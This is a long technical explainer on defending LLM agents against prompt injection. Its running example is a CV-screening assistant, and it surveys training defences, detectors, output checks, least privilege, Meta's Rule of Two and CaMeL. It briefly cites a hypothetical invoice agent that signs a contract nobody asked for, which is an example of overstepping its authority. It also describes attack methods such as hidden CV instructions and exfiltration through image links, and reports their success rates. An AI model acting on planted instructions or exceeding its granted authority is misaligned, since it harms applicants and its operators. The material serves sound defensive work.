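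*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) states the rule precisely. The rule starts with every possible reply and keeps only those that satisfy the system message. It then narrows them by the developer's instructions, then the user's, then any in the tool results. It disregards a source's instructions if they would leave no reply.

Taken literally, this rule resolves conflicts between instructions but does not separate instructions from data. If the system prompt tells the recruiting assistant to give a score and doesn't mention email, a CV containing an instruction to send an email doesn't conflict with it. OpenAI does classify tool results as untrusted, but a developer who relies on the hierarchy would be wise to state that CVs have no authority to give instructions.

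*IH-Challenge* is a set of training tasks built around such conflicts. The tasks are deliberately easy, such as producing valid JSON or keeping a PIN secret, so that a failure reflects poor handling of the conflict rather than a lack of skill. An attacking model writes a lower-priority message, tests it on the current version of the model being trained, and revises it. Python code grades the replies. Some tasks penalize needless refusals, because a model could otherwise score well by refusing anything that mentions a password.

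Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, in this way. Its average score across 16 robustness tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. On OpenAI's internal test of prompt injection against agents, which uses a fixed set of attacks, the share it resisted rose from 44% to 100%. However, its win rate in chat comparisons with an older OpenAI model fell slightly, from 71% to 66%.

Human testers did better against the trained model than the fixed attacks did. Guo and colleagues hired 127 testers, who could refine their attacks after seeing the replies, and offered bounties, usually $510 for each pairing of a model and a task type. The testers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks with the original model and 11.7% with the trained one. The latter rate fell to 7.1% when the trained model also checked its own output for violations. These tasks differed from those in the prompt injection test, so persistence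 doesn't explain the whole gap. But when they trained an attacking model against a frozen copy of the defender, the attacker's success rate started low and then climbed.

Reminders in the prompt, such as repeating the system's instructions after the untrusted text, helped the original GPT-5-Mini. For the trained version, the defences that Guo and colleagues added around the model generally reduced capability more than they improved robustness, and some reduced both. So a developer who adopted such measures for an older model should test them again after switching to a newer one.

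In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind similarly found that training a model on attacks can make it harder to exploit without noticeably harming its other abilities, but is not sufficient by itself. They also found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack, so developers can't count on general progress to solve the problem.

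### Structured queries and preference training

StruQ, short for "structured queries", comes closest in spirit to the database remedy. The application sends instructions and untrusted data as separate types of message, and developers train the model to follow only the instructions. *SecAlign* (2024) improved the training. It took an ordinary task, such as giving a recipe for a named dish, planted an unrelated question in the data, and trained the model to prefer answering the original task over the planted question.

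In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found a serious flaw in this recipe when they applied it to agents. SecAlign always put the planted question at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an agent's request, the last instruction is often the user's real one, so the model sometimes returned nothing. They instead put about half of the planted questions at the beginning, and used the model's own earlier answers as training examples. The table compares the results for Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta whose weights anyone can download.

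| | No defence | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks completed without an attack (AgentDojo) | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| Successful injections in agent tasks (AgentDojo) | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Web tasks completed without an attack (WASP) | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| Successful injections in single exchanges (SEP) | 99.7% | 12.4% | 4.0% |
| Success of an attack optimised against the model (AlpacaFarm) | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

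SecAlign's perfect score against injections in agent tasks means very little because the model could hardly complete a task. The jump to 84.5% in the last column also calls for caution because Chen and colleagues could not fully explain it and did not see it in other models. On the newer Qwen3.6-27B, their method cut successful injections from 26.7% to 2.2% and left task completion almost unchanged (89.7% before and 87.6% after).

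In the last row, the attacker uses the model's internal calculations to search for text that works. This requires access to the weights, which an attacker would have for Llama but not for a closed commercial model. Even so, a defence that stops 98% of ordinary injections and about half of optimised ones is much weaker than a parameterised query, and Chen and colleagues say they have not solved the problem.

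### Changing how the model represents data

With all of these methods, "write" has the same embedding in the instructions and in the CV. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) instead groups the numbers in each data token's embedding into pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x). The embedding itself then indicates whether a word is part of the instructions or the data. Because the application assigns these roles, nothing written in a CV can change them.

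Zverev and colleagues applied the design to six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and trained them on ordinary tasks, with no examples of attacks. To measure separation, they placed an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of a request, and gave credit when a model carried it out in the instruction part but not in the data part. Scores were 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than those of conventional models, which used delimiters and an explanatory prompt. On four tests of indirect prompt injection, average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9%, from 15.3% to 8.8%, from 45.6% to 28.1% and from 45% to 36%. An earlier design called ISE, which adds a learned offset to the data's embeddings instead of rotating them, barely improved on the conventional models.

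The rotation seems to be the cause. When Zverev and colleagues gave the planted text the embeddings of instructions, the model followed it almost twice as often.

Zverev and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell instructions from data using one model's internal activations. With ASIDE, the classifier was right every time from the start of processing. Yet models with this design still followed more than a quarter of the injections on two of the four tests. Overlap between trusted and untrusted text, which is central to Pant and colleagues' proof, is therefore only part of the problem. A model can have a clear signal that a sentence is data and still follow it, because rotated and unrotated tokens feed into the same attention sums. The ASIDE tests covered only single exchanges, so they don't show how the design would perform in an agent that reads dozens of tool results.

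### Whether a low failure rate is enough

One reply to the NCSC is that few security measures are perfect, and a learned boundary that rarely fails may be good enough. This seems right for some uses. In the study of real CVs from hireEZ, fewer than one in a thousand contained a hidden instruction. If the recruiting assistant followed 2% of the ones it read, an employer with 100,000 applications would get about two wrongly raised scores. Tired human screeners would probably do no better.

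That calculation assumes that attackers don't learn. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) argues that when the separation is only probabilistic, an attacker can use an optimiser to find the exceptions. Attackers can also reuse the exceptions they find. Shi and colleagues worry most about attacks that take little effort to build and work on many users at once. If a successful text spread among job candidates, the 2% figure would soon be out of date. Guo and colleagues' testers succeeded on only 0.4% of individual attempts against the trained model, but they made about 52 attempts per task.

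An acceptable failure rate therefore depends on how easily attackers can practise and how much harm a single success could do. A candidate usually submits one CV and never sees the score, whereas someone attacking a public chatbot sees every reply. But candidates who know which commercial model an employer uses could rehearse on it at home. The harm from a wrong score is limited to one vacancy, and a recruiter may catch the error at interview. If the assistant can open other applicants' files and send email, a 2% failure rate is far too high, because one success could expose all of those files.

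David C's position is compatible with this. The post recommends marking data to make attacks harder, and its advice against using a model applies only where the remaining risk is intolerable. A low failure rate is therefore a good reason to use a model for modest tasks, but the safeguards in ordinary code, which David C considers more important, are still needed.

Even perfect separation would not protect an agent from false data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that such data can corrupt an agent's work, for example through the arguments the agent passes to a tool, even when the agent follows no outside instruction. Most of the hidden text in the hireEZ CVs was false data, and a parameterised query would have stored it without raising an error.

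## How should input be checked before it enters a prompt, and what should be kept out?

A recruiting website that only stores applications can check each field on arrival and rely on parameterised queries for the rest. Prompts have no equivalent of parameterised queries, so a site that passes applications to a model depends more on the checks its own code makes before and after the model runs. Those checks still work well on numbers, dates and choices from a list, but they can do much less with a CV.

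### One application, from form to score

Suppose the application form asks for a vacancy number, years of experience, a name, a covering letter and an attached CV. The program first has to record where each piece of text came from, because the source can't be reliably worked out from the text later. Even a company's own database may contain text written by outsiders. Agents on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents, read customer records, some of which begin as entries in web forms. PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* describes how an attacker could use such an entry to manipulate what an agent writes. A developer who checked only "external" input, and counted the customer database as internal, would leave that entry unchecked.

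Ordinary code then checks the format of each field.

| Field | What ordinary code can check | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Vacancy number | It is on the list of open vacancies | The wrong vacancy |
| Years of experience | It is a whole number from 0 to 60 | A false number |
| Name | Length and permitted characters | A short instruction |
| Covering letter | Length, character encoding, invisible characters | An instruction in ordinary words |
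| CV | File type and size, then the same checks on its text | An instruction, or invented experience |

Where a developer can replace a free-text question with a menu or a limited number, such as a whole number from 0 to 60, that field no longer carries a risk of injection because users can't enter an instruction in it. Names are harder to restrict because they require spaces, apostrophes (as in O'Brien) and letters from many alphabets, which are enough to write an instruction.

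Salesforce's *Validate User-Controlled Data Added to a Prompt* recommends checking data against a list of acceptable characters or words and a length limit, and leaving any data that fails out of the prompt. The length limit makes some attacks harder, such as those that set up an elaborate role for the model to play. But a limit that allows a CV of a page or two also leaves room for a malicious instruction, which needs only a line. If a CV is rejected, somebody then has to read it.

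Ordinary code is better suited to catching invisible characters. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* lists the ones to look for in source code and agents' output, including zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen, and bidirectional overrides, which change the order in which text appears. A program can find every one of them, but some have legitimate uses. Persian spelling and many emoji use a zero-width character, so a site that rejected every file containing one would turn away genuine candidates. The check also misses white text on a white page, which consists of ordinary letters.

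Next, the program fills the placeholders in its template. In *Use Random Sequence Enclosures and Prompt Sandwiching*, Salesforce advises developers to surround untrusted data with a fresh random sequence and repeat the instructions after the data. Choosing which fields get a placeholder may matter more. The program can use the vacancy number to look up the job description, so the model never receives what the candidate typed in that field. If scoring doesn't require a name or home address, leaving them out gives an attacker fewer places to insert text and reduces the personal data the model could leak.

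The model then reads the assembled prompt, and no ordinary check can control how much weight it gives each sentence. Once it answers, ordinary code can check the format the developer chose, for example by rejecting anything other than a whole number from 0 to 100. But if hidden text has raised a candidate's score from 40 to 95, the answer still passes that check.

### Lists of forbidden phrases

Developers can search the free text for phrases that attackers commonly use and block any CV that contains one. The gateway that Curry and Beanish describe can block known patterns this way. David C advises developers to be wary of this approach because an attacker can reword an instruction in infinitely many ways.

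A list of blocked inputs is harder to complete for prompts than for databases. A database accepts only one grammar, so an attack has to contain characters or keywords that fit it. A model can follow an instruction that is paraphrased, misspelled or translated, and this tolerance is a large part of why people use models. A complete list would need an entry for every wording the model can follow, and a more capable model can follow more of them.

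Blocklists also reject innocent text. A candidate may ask the recruiter to disregard an earlier application with the wrong phone number, and a security researcher's CV may well mention prompt injection by name. A more specific list would let such text through but would also be easier to evade.

A phrase list can still be useful as an alarm. It takes very little compute, gives the same result for the same input, and should catch applicants who paste in a well-known text. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their early failures may expose them. Logs of full CVs contain personal data, so they need protection too.

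### Classifier filters

A classifier filter is a model, usually small, that scores how likely a piece of text is to contain an injection. The program blocks text that scores above a chosen threshold. Because a classifier learns from examples, it can recognise wordings that nobody has put on a list. It also makes mistakes, so a developer has to weigh the attacks it misses against the harmless text it blocks.

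*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compares fifteen publicly released detectors on the kind of text an agent's filter would see in practice. Liu ran the tool calls that solve the tasks in two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without a model or any attacks, so every result was known to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks, reran the calls and labelled each result that changed as injected. A third benchmark, BIPIA, supplied emails, tables and programming answers, with and without planted attacks. The table gives the results for six of the detectors.

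| Detector | Harmless tool results flagged (AgentDojo) | Tasks stopped (AgentDojo) | Attacks caught (AgentDojo) | Attacks caught (τ-bench) | Attacks caught (BIPIA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M), from Meta | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sentinel, from Qualifire | 0.9% | 3.1% | 61.1% | 21.9% | 4.6% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
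| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

The two columns on false alarms use each detector's normal threshold. For the other three columns, Liu adjusted the threshold so that each detector flagged 1% of harmless text. Liu made this adjustment on the same texts used for the test, which makes the detectors look slightly better than they are.

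A detector's false alarms add up because an agent reads many tool results for each task. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30% of harmless results, which stopped 69% of the tasks. Even at a rate of 1%, an agent that read 30 results would have about a 26% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors were independent. Detectors can flag even routine text, as when PIGuard gave the maximum score to a tool's confirmation that it had updated a password. Testing a detector on ordinary prose may not reveal the problem, since ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of web pages.

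Detection rates varied so much between benchmarks that a good score on one did little to predict the score on another. The 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs in PIGuard's published training data help explain why it came first on that benchmark. The same data includes 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, though only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the results containing those attacks and 55.8% of the results containing attacks that weren't in the data. Training on an attack's wording apparently didn't help when the surrounding text was new. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks after training on documents and tool results with planted instructions, and Liu found no copies of the benchmarks' attacks in its training sources.

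A maker's own figures can therefore be a poor guide to how a detector will perform elsewhere. *CourtGuard* (2025) reports that Sentinel scores 97.6% on a benchmark from Qualifire, which also built Sentinel. That score and Liu's detection rates measure different things, so they don't contradict each other, but a buyer who saw only the higher number would expect too much of the detector.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different method. Fomin, who works for the security company Zenity, trained classifiers on a language model's internal activations, using 18 datasets of harmless and malicious text. When the test text came from the same datasets as the training text, the classifiers scored a random malicious sample higher than a random harmless one 99.6% of the time. When Fomin left a whole dataset out of training and tested on it, the figure fell to 91.2%.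 This may be partly because datasets are easy to tell apart. If every email from one archive in the training data is harmless, a classifier can get those emails right by recognising the archive.

Fomin also tested ready-made detectors. Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3% of indirect injections and flagged 0.4% of harmless text. ProtectAI v2 caught 8% of indirect injections and flagged 4.2% of harmless text. A detector from Deepset caught 99.8% of attacks of all kinds but flagged 82.4% of harmless text, which makes it useless as a filter.

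Developers can instead ask a general-purpose model to judge each text. In Liu's study, two such judges, given the user's request for context, caught between 54% and 78% of attacks on the agent benchmarks at a 1% false-alarm rate, fewer than the best dedicated detectors. Results depend heavily on the wording of the judge's prompt. Fomin tried four versions with one model, and detection of indirect injections ranged from 11% to 93%. The version that caught 93% also flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails from BIPIA. The judges in both studies were small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so a current leading model may well do better, though it would cost more per text.

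When few CVs contain attacks, even a filter with a good detection rate can flag mostly innocent applications. Suppose one CV in a thousand contains a hidden instruction, slightly more than in the hireEZ study, and a filter catches 82% of these with a 1% false-alarm rate. Out of 100,000 CVs, it would flag 82 of the 100 attacks and about 1,000 innocent applications. A recruiter who rejected every flagged CV would turn away about twelve honest candidates for every dishonest one, so it would be fairer to have someone review the flagged CVs. A filter that looks for instructions would also miss hidden lists of invented experience.

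These rates are for attacks that nobody had adapted to the detector, so Liu treats them as upper bounds and recommends using detectors alongside safeguards in the surrounding system. Liu didn't test commercial services, which may do better or worse. David C advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection and to look for suppliers who understand how their product reduces the risk.

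### Salesforce's rules for prompts

Some companies require developers to follow this kind of advice if they want to sell their products. Salesforce's *Secure Your Agentforce Prompts* sets requirements for every product that includes prompts and is listed on AgentExchange, a marketplace for Agentforce add-ons.

Developers must not write secrets or other sensitive data into a prompt. They can use merge fields, Salesforce's version of placeholders, to add a user's input or a customer's data just before the prompt goes to the model. Prompts also must not ask users for authentication tokens, Salesforce's term for passwords and API keys (codes that programs use to identify themselves to a service). A password that someone types into a conversation becomes part of the text, and the harness may resend it to the model with every later request. Salesforce does allow prompts to verify a user by requesting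 a one-time password, which normally stops working soon after use.

The rule on storage mainly protects the prompt from changes. Customers who install an add-on can read and copy its prompt templates but can't modify the originals. Any key in a template would therefore be visible to every customer who installs the add-on. Salesforce recommends its approved storage methods wherever possible and lets developers write prompts directly into their code where those methods aren't enough.

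Developers must also guard prompts against prompt injection, and Salesforce lets them choose how. Its *Design Security-Hardened Prompts* recommends stating the model's role, the topics it should handle and the format of its answers. If a prompt includes untrusted data, developers should state in the prompt that the data must not alter or override the instructions.

Some of these rules are easier for a reviewer to check than others. A program can search a template for keys, and a person can see whether it asks for a password. A reviewer can also confirm that the template includes the sentence about untrusted data, but not that the model will follow it.

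### Secrets in system prompts

In *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, OWASP extends the rule about secrets by advising developers against two different mistakes, treating a system prompt as a secret and using it as a security control.

If a system prompt contains a database password, anyone who gets the model to repeat its instructions can use that password, perhaps to log in to the database without going through the model. The remedy is to keep the password in a system that the model can't read directly. The harness can then connect to the database and give the model only the result.

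OWASP's example of the other mistake is a bank chatbot whose system prompt limits transactions to $5,000 a day. Hiding the limit would achieve little, because attackers can usually work out such rules by sending messages and observing the replies. The security problem arises if the limit exists only in the prompt, because a customer who gets the model to ignore it can then exceed it. A check in the bank's payment software would refuse the transaction whatever the model wrote. OWASP wants such controls to be deterministic and auditable, and doesn't consider current models suitable for enforcing them.

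A system prompt can also leak through the software around the model. Open WebUI is an open-source program for chatting with language models, and administrators can set a system prompt for each model. *Open WebUI Exposes System Prompt to Regular User* (2026), a July entry in the OSV database of open-source software flaws, reports that the server sent these prompts to ordinary users whenever they logged in, as part of its normal response to a request for the list of models. Instructing the model to keep its prompt confidential would not have prevented the leak, because the model did not produce that response.

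In August, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list of risks, which replaces system prompt leakage with "hidden context exposure". As Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains, the new entry also covers tool definitions, retrieved policy documents, and anything else in the request that the user doesn't see. OWASP tells developers to assume that people can discover all of it. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that hidden context should not be the *sole* control over authorisation or policy, which is slightly softer than the 2025 wording. The change seems sensible, because mentioning a bank's payment limit in the prompt can save customers from attempting payments that will fail, as long as the payment software enforces the limit too.

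Secrets are often in files near the code that a coding agent works on. OWASP's cheat sheet recommends configuring the agent to exclude files that hold passwords and keys, and notes that a project's .gitignore file won't do this. That file tells Git, the version-control program, what to leave out, but an agent reads the disk directly. The cheat sheet suggests keeping secrets in environment variables (settings that the operating system passes to a program) or in a separate vault. Environment variables are the weaker choice for an agent with a shell tool, because it can usually print them with one command.

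### Checking the model's answer

Anyone who can influence a prompt can influence the model's output. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* therefore tells developers to treat the model like any other user and validate what it sends to the rest of the system.

The right check depends on where the model's answer is going. If the recruiting assistant writes a sentence explaining each score, the program should encode that sentence before a web page displays it, so that the browser shows any code in it as plain text instead of running it. Before storing the sentence in a database, the program should supply it as a value in a parameterised query. This protects the database from the model's output, though the same technique can't protect the model from the CV. OWASP also warns against passing answers directly to a system shell, where an attacker's text could run as a command.

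Parameterised queries offer less protection when the model writes the whole query. Some products let people ask questions about a database in English and have a model write the SQL, so the developer can't fix the command's structure in advance. In OWASP's example, a user asks for a query that deletes every table, and the program runs it without checking it. Giving the model a read-only database account would prevent the deletion more reliably than inspecting each query.

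An answer can also leak data without running any code. Some programs automatically fetch images linked in an answer, and an image's address can carry text from the conversation to whoever runs the server. OWASP's cheat sheet recommends removing or neutralising image tags and hidden links before anyone views the output. PromptArmor notes that several attacks on Agentforce depend on the attacker's link appearing in the agent's answer. Links are easier to check than sentences because ordinary code can compare an address with a list of approved sites. The 2026 edition of OWASP's list also covers terminal windows, where control codes in an answer can change what the terminal displays or does.

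The cheat sheet advises that an agent also treat another agent's answer as untrusted input. Otherwise, an instruction in a CV could pass through the first agent's summary to a second agent that has more access. The cheat sheet also advises against passing on the full conversation or raw tool results without cleaning them.

A schema can narrow what gets passed on. It is a description of the required format that ordinary code can check automatically. For the recruiting assistant, a valid answer might look like this:

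```
{"application": 4171, "score": 82, "next_step": "interview"}
```

The program can check that the application number matches the one it sent, that the score is a whole number from 0 to 100, and that the next step is one of three permitted values. An answer in this format cannot contain a link or a command. If the developer adds a field for the model's reasons, the answer will again include free text, and the program will need to encode that text and check its links.

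A schema can't verify that the score is right. A score of 82 passes validation whether it reflects ten years of relevant work, a hidden instruction or a mistake. OWASP's 2025 list likewise separates output handling from overreliance on a model's accuracy.

Evidence from the 2026 edition suggests that developers underestimate the risk of wrong answers. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents involving language models from public databases and could classify 6,639 of them. According to Invicti, practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom of the list of risks, but it ranked near the top in the incident data, the widest gap for any entry. Public databases record incidents unevenly, and OWASP gave them only a quarter of the weight in its ranking. Still, OWASP warns that "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action" when the answer triggers a tool call.

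Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that OWASP's broader advice is to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions and to limit what its outputs can reach. If the assistant's score only determines the order in which a recruiter reads the CVs, the recruiter can notice that a candidate with 95 points has never done the job. But if the program sends rejections based on the score, a score that is correctly formatted but wrong can get a candidate rejected before anyone has checked it.

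## How is least privilege applied to an agent?

Developers can limit what a model is able to do in response to a hostile CV, even though nobody can guarantee how it will respond. They follow the principle of least privilege from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under this principle, every program and user should have only "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", as quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege* (2005).

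Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason for least privilege was to limit the damage from accidents and errors, so the principle applies to an agent even when nobody is attacking it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that processes invoices and notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. The agent tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor and the amount are within its limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do.

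### A rule in the prompt and a missing tool

Suppose the recruiting assistant should never send email. The developer could remove the email tool. The model might still write a call to it, perhaps because a CV contained an instruction to send email, but the harness would have no email tool to run. If the developer instead left the tool in place and wrote "do not send email" in the system prompt, each request would still include a description of a working email tool, and only the model's compliance with that sentence would prevent its use.

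Removing the email tool stops an agent from sending email unless the developer has overlooked another way to send it. This is easy to overlook because an agent with a shell can often send email from the command line. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) point out that even `find`, a standard command for locating files, can run code on the files it matches. They recommend giving the agent a purpose-built search tool instead. OWASP advises developers to block a coding agent's outbound network access when the task doesn't need it, and to withhold email, payment and administrative tools.

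If the assistant does need to send some email, the developer can offer a narrower tool that takes only an application number and sends a fixed acknowledgement to the address on file. Malicious instructions in a CV could then do very little harm through that tool.

Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, studied the source code of eleven coding-agent harnesses. For eight of them, they could compare versions about ninety days apart, and they found that behavioural policy was moving from prose in the prompt to structured configuration. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how such configuration usually works. Users set preferences, projects specify which files an agent may open and which commands need approval, and organisations impose limits that no project can override. People can read, version and audit these rules more easily than instructions scattered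 through a long prompt.

Configuration limits an agent's privileges only if the harness enforces it, and enforcement varies widely. Barbaste and colleagues found that Mini-SWE-Agent, a research agent of about 100 lines of code, limits only cost and the number of steps, while Codex combines policy rules, a model that reviews approval requests and an operating-system sandbox.

### Whose privileges should the agent have?

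David C quotes a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. For example, a job candidate can submit an application and perhaps check its status, but can't open other people's applications, send email from the company's address or reject a rival. An assistant shouldn't be able to do any of those last three things either while it is reading that candidate's CV.

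The privileges have to stay low until a new conversation starts without the CV, because the harness normally resends the whole conversation with every request. The rule also suggests reading each CV in a separate conversation, since no candidate has the right to affect another's score. Taken literally, the rule would prevent the assistant from scoring anyone, because candidates aren't allowed to set their own scores, so the developer has to make an exception for the score and accept that a CV might corrupt it.

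An agent may also have privileges that its user lacks. Many programs connect to company systems through a service account, which belongs to the program and often has broad access. An assistant with such an account could become a confused deputy by showing a marketing manager the applications for a job in finance. Curry and Chuvakin advise against broad service accounts and recommend passing the user's own identity and permissions to every system the agent contacts. The applicant database could then refuse the marketing manager's request, regardless of the model's output.

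They say agents "should be instructed" to pass on this identity, but it would be safer for the harness to do it, because a model may not follow the instruction. In OpenAI's version, the agent also has its own identity, so that people reading the logs can tell its actions from an employee's. Each task gets a token that states the task's purpose and scope. The harness exchanges the token for short-lived credentials that work for one resource and one kind of action, and the model never sees these credentials.

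Passing on the user's identity prevents users from getting more access through the agent than they already have. It does much less against indirect prompt injection. For example, an assistant with the permissions of a recruiter who can open every application can also open them all, and text hidden in one CV could exploit that access. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore treat the user's permissions as a maximum and recommend giving the agent as few of them as possible.

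### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published in October of that year, offers a quick way to decide what to remove. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs to read untrusted text, access sensitive data and send data out should not run without supervision, such as human approval, because an attacker needs all three abilities to steal data through it. Removing any one of them prevents the theft.

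A recruiting assistant that reads CVs, opens other applicants' files and sends email has all three properties. Restricting it to trusted input would defeat its purpose, since CVs come from strangers. The developer could deny it access to the other files, and it could still score one CV at a time and send acknowledgements. Alternatively, the developer could let it compare candidates and draft emails, but leave the sending to a recruiter. An agent's combination of properties can also change within a session. In Meta's example, an agent starts on the open internet and permanently loses its ability to communicate externally before it reaches internal systems.

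The rule is easy to apply because its categories are broad. Adding a note and deleting a database fall into the same one, for example, so developers still have to consider each tool separately. Meta calls the rule a supplement to least privilege and says it doesn't address the agent's own mistakes or less serious results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in an answer. For a recruiter, misinformation is the main worry. A recruiting assistant that only drafts emails satisfies the rule, but an applicant could still use prompt injection to be ranked first.

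### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from a stricter principle. Once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action that could cause harm. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current models, so each of their six patterns limits the agent's flexibility.

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still affect |
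|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Which listed action it chooses, if the text is in the user's request |
| Plan then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any outside data | The content of those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted answer, which another step combines with the rest | The answer about that document |
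| Dual LLM | A privileged model uses tools but never reads untrusted data; a quarantined model reads the data but has no tools | The values that the quarantined model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | The data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The harness removes the user's request once the model has acted on it | The action taken before the removal |

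One of the ten case studies is a CV-screening assistant. The simplest design puts the recruiter's question, the job requirements and all the CVs in one prompt. Any candidate can then put instructions in their CV to promote themselves or discredit other candidates. The model may also struggle with more than a few dozen CVs.

The map-reduce version takes three steps. A model that has seen no CVs first writes the ranking criteria. The program then makes a separate model call for each CV, without tools, and accepts only fixed fields such as years of experience, experience in a particular industry and education level. Finally, ordinary code ranks the candidates using those fields.

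Hidden text in a CV can still inflate its author's years of experience, but the author could have done that by lying openly. It can't lower a rival's ranking, because the model call that reads it never handles the rival's CV. It can't pass an instruction to the ranking step either, because the fields accept only numbers and predefined categories.

Recruiters may also want an explanation of the ranking, but an ordinary written summary would reintroduce free text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore use the dual LLM pattern. A privileged model writes a sentence with blanks, such as one saying how many more years of experience the best candidate has than the others, and a short program to calculate the number. Quarantined models supply each candidate's years of experience. The recruiter gets a readable sentence with no wording from a CV, though it will omit any unusual strength that nobody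 thought to ask about.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) develops the code-then-execute pattern into a full system. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced it in 2025. In CaMeL, a capability is a label on a piece of data that records where the data came from and who may read it, whereas a capability in Hardy's sense lets its holder use a file.

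Suppose a recruiter asks the assistant to acknowledge application 4171. A privileged model receives the request and the tool descriptions, but not the application. It writes a plan in a restricted form of Python:

```
cv = read_application(4171)
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the email address", cv)
send_email(address, "We have received your application.")
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the plan line by line. It opens the CV and gives it to the quarantined model, which has no tools. It stores the answer as `address`, which the privileged model never reads. If the CV contains a hidden instruction to forward other applications, the quarantined model might return the wrong text, but it can't add a line to the plan.

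The interpreter also labels `cv` with its source and permitted readers. `address` inherits those labels because it comes from `cv`. Before the interpreter sends the email, it runs a policy, a short Python function that allows or denies the call based on the tool, the arguments and their labels.

The example plan could easily fail here. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a sample policy that forbids direct messages to any recipient taken from untrusted data. The same rule for email would block the acknowledgement because the address came from a CV, even though the recruiter asked for the email to be sent. To avoid this, the developer could use an address the candidate has verified, ask the recruiter to confirm the one in the CV, or write a looser policy.

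Even so, a policy of this kind can make finer distinctions than a sandbox. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a sandbox that permits outgoing email lets an agent send sensitive data in a plausible message. CaMeL can allow or refuse each message based on where its contents came from.

### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls CaMeL's central guarantee control-flow integrity. The agent can make only the tool calls that its plan allows, and the plan depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can determine which of the plan's branches the agent takes, but it can't add a new one. Policies also restrict the data passed to each tool, for example by forbidding the agent to email private data to someone who isn't entitled to read it.

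A CV can still mislead the quarantined model about a candidate's experience. The guarantee also doesn't help much when the user wants the agent to follow untrusted text, for example by reading a bill and following its payment instructions. CaMeL's threat model excludes that case, according to *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026).

The guarantee also depends on the interpreter tracking every label correctly. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter misses some indirect ways for one value to influence another, and that the loop for retrying failed plans runs outside the tracking, so secrets can leak. They built their own system, with an agent called Randori, and proved in the proof-checking language Lean that its interpreter tracks labels correctly. The proof still depends on developers labeling each data source correctly and putting checks on the sensitive tools.

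Another gap appears when one CaMeL agent delegates to another, because the second agent treats the whole request as coming from its user, including any summary of outside data. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this with multi-CaMeL, which sends instructions and untrusted values through separate channels. This resembles a parameterised query because the second agent's planning model never reads the values.

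In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The last improvement is tiny on these attacks, but the stronger reason to adopt multi-CaMeL is that an attacker who knew about the gap left by running CaMeL separately could target it.

### The cost in completed tasks

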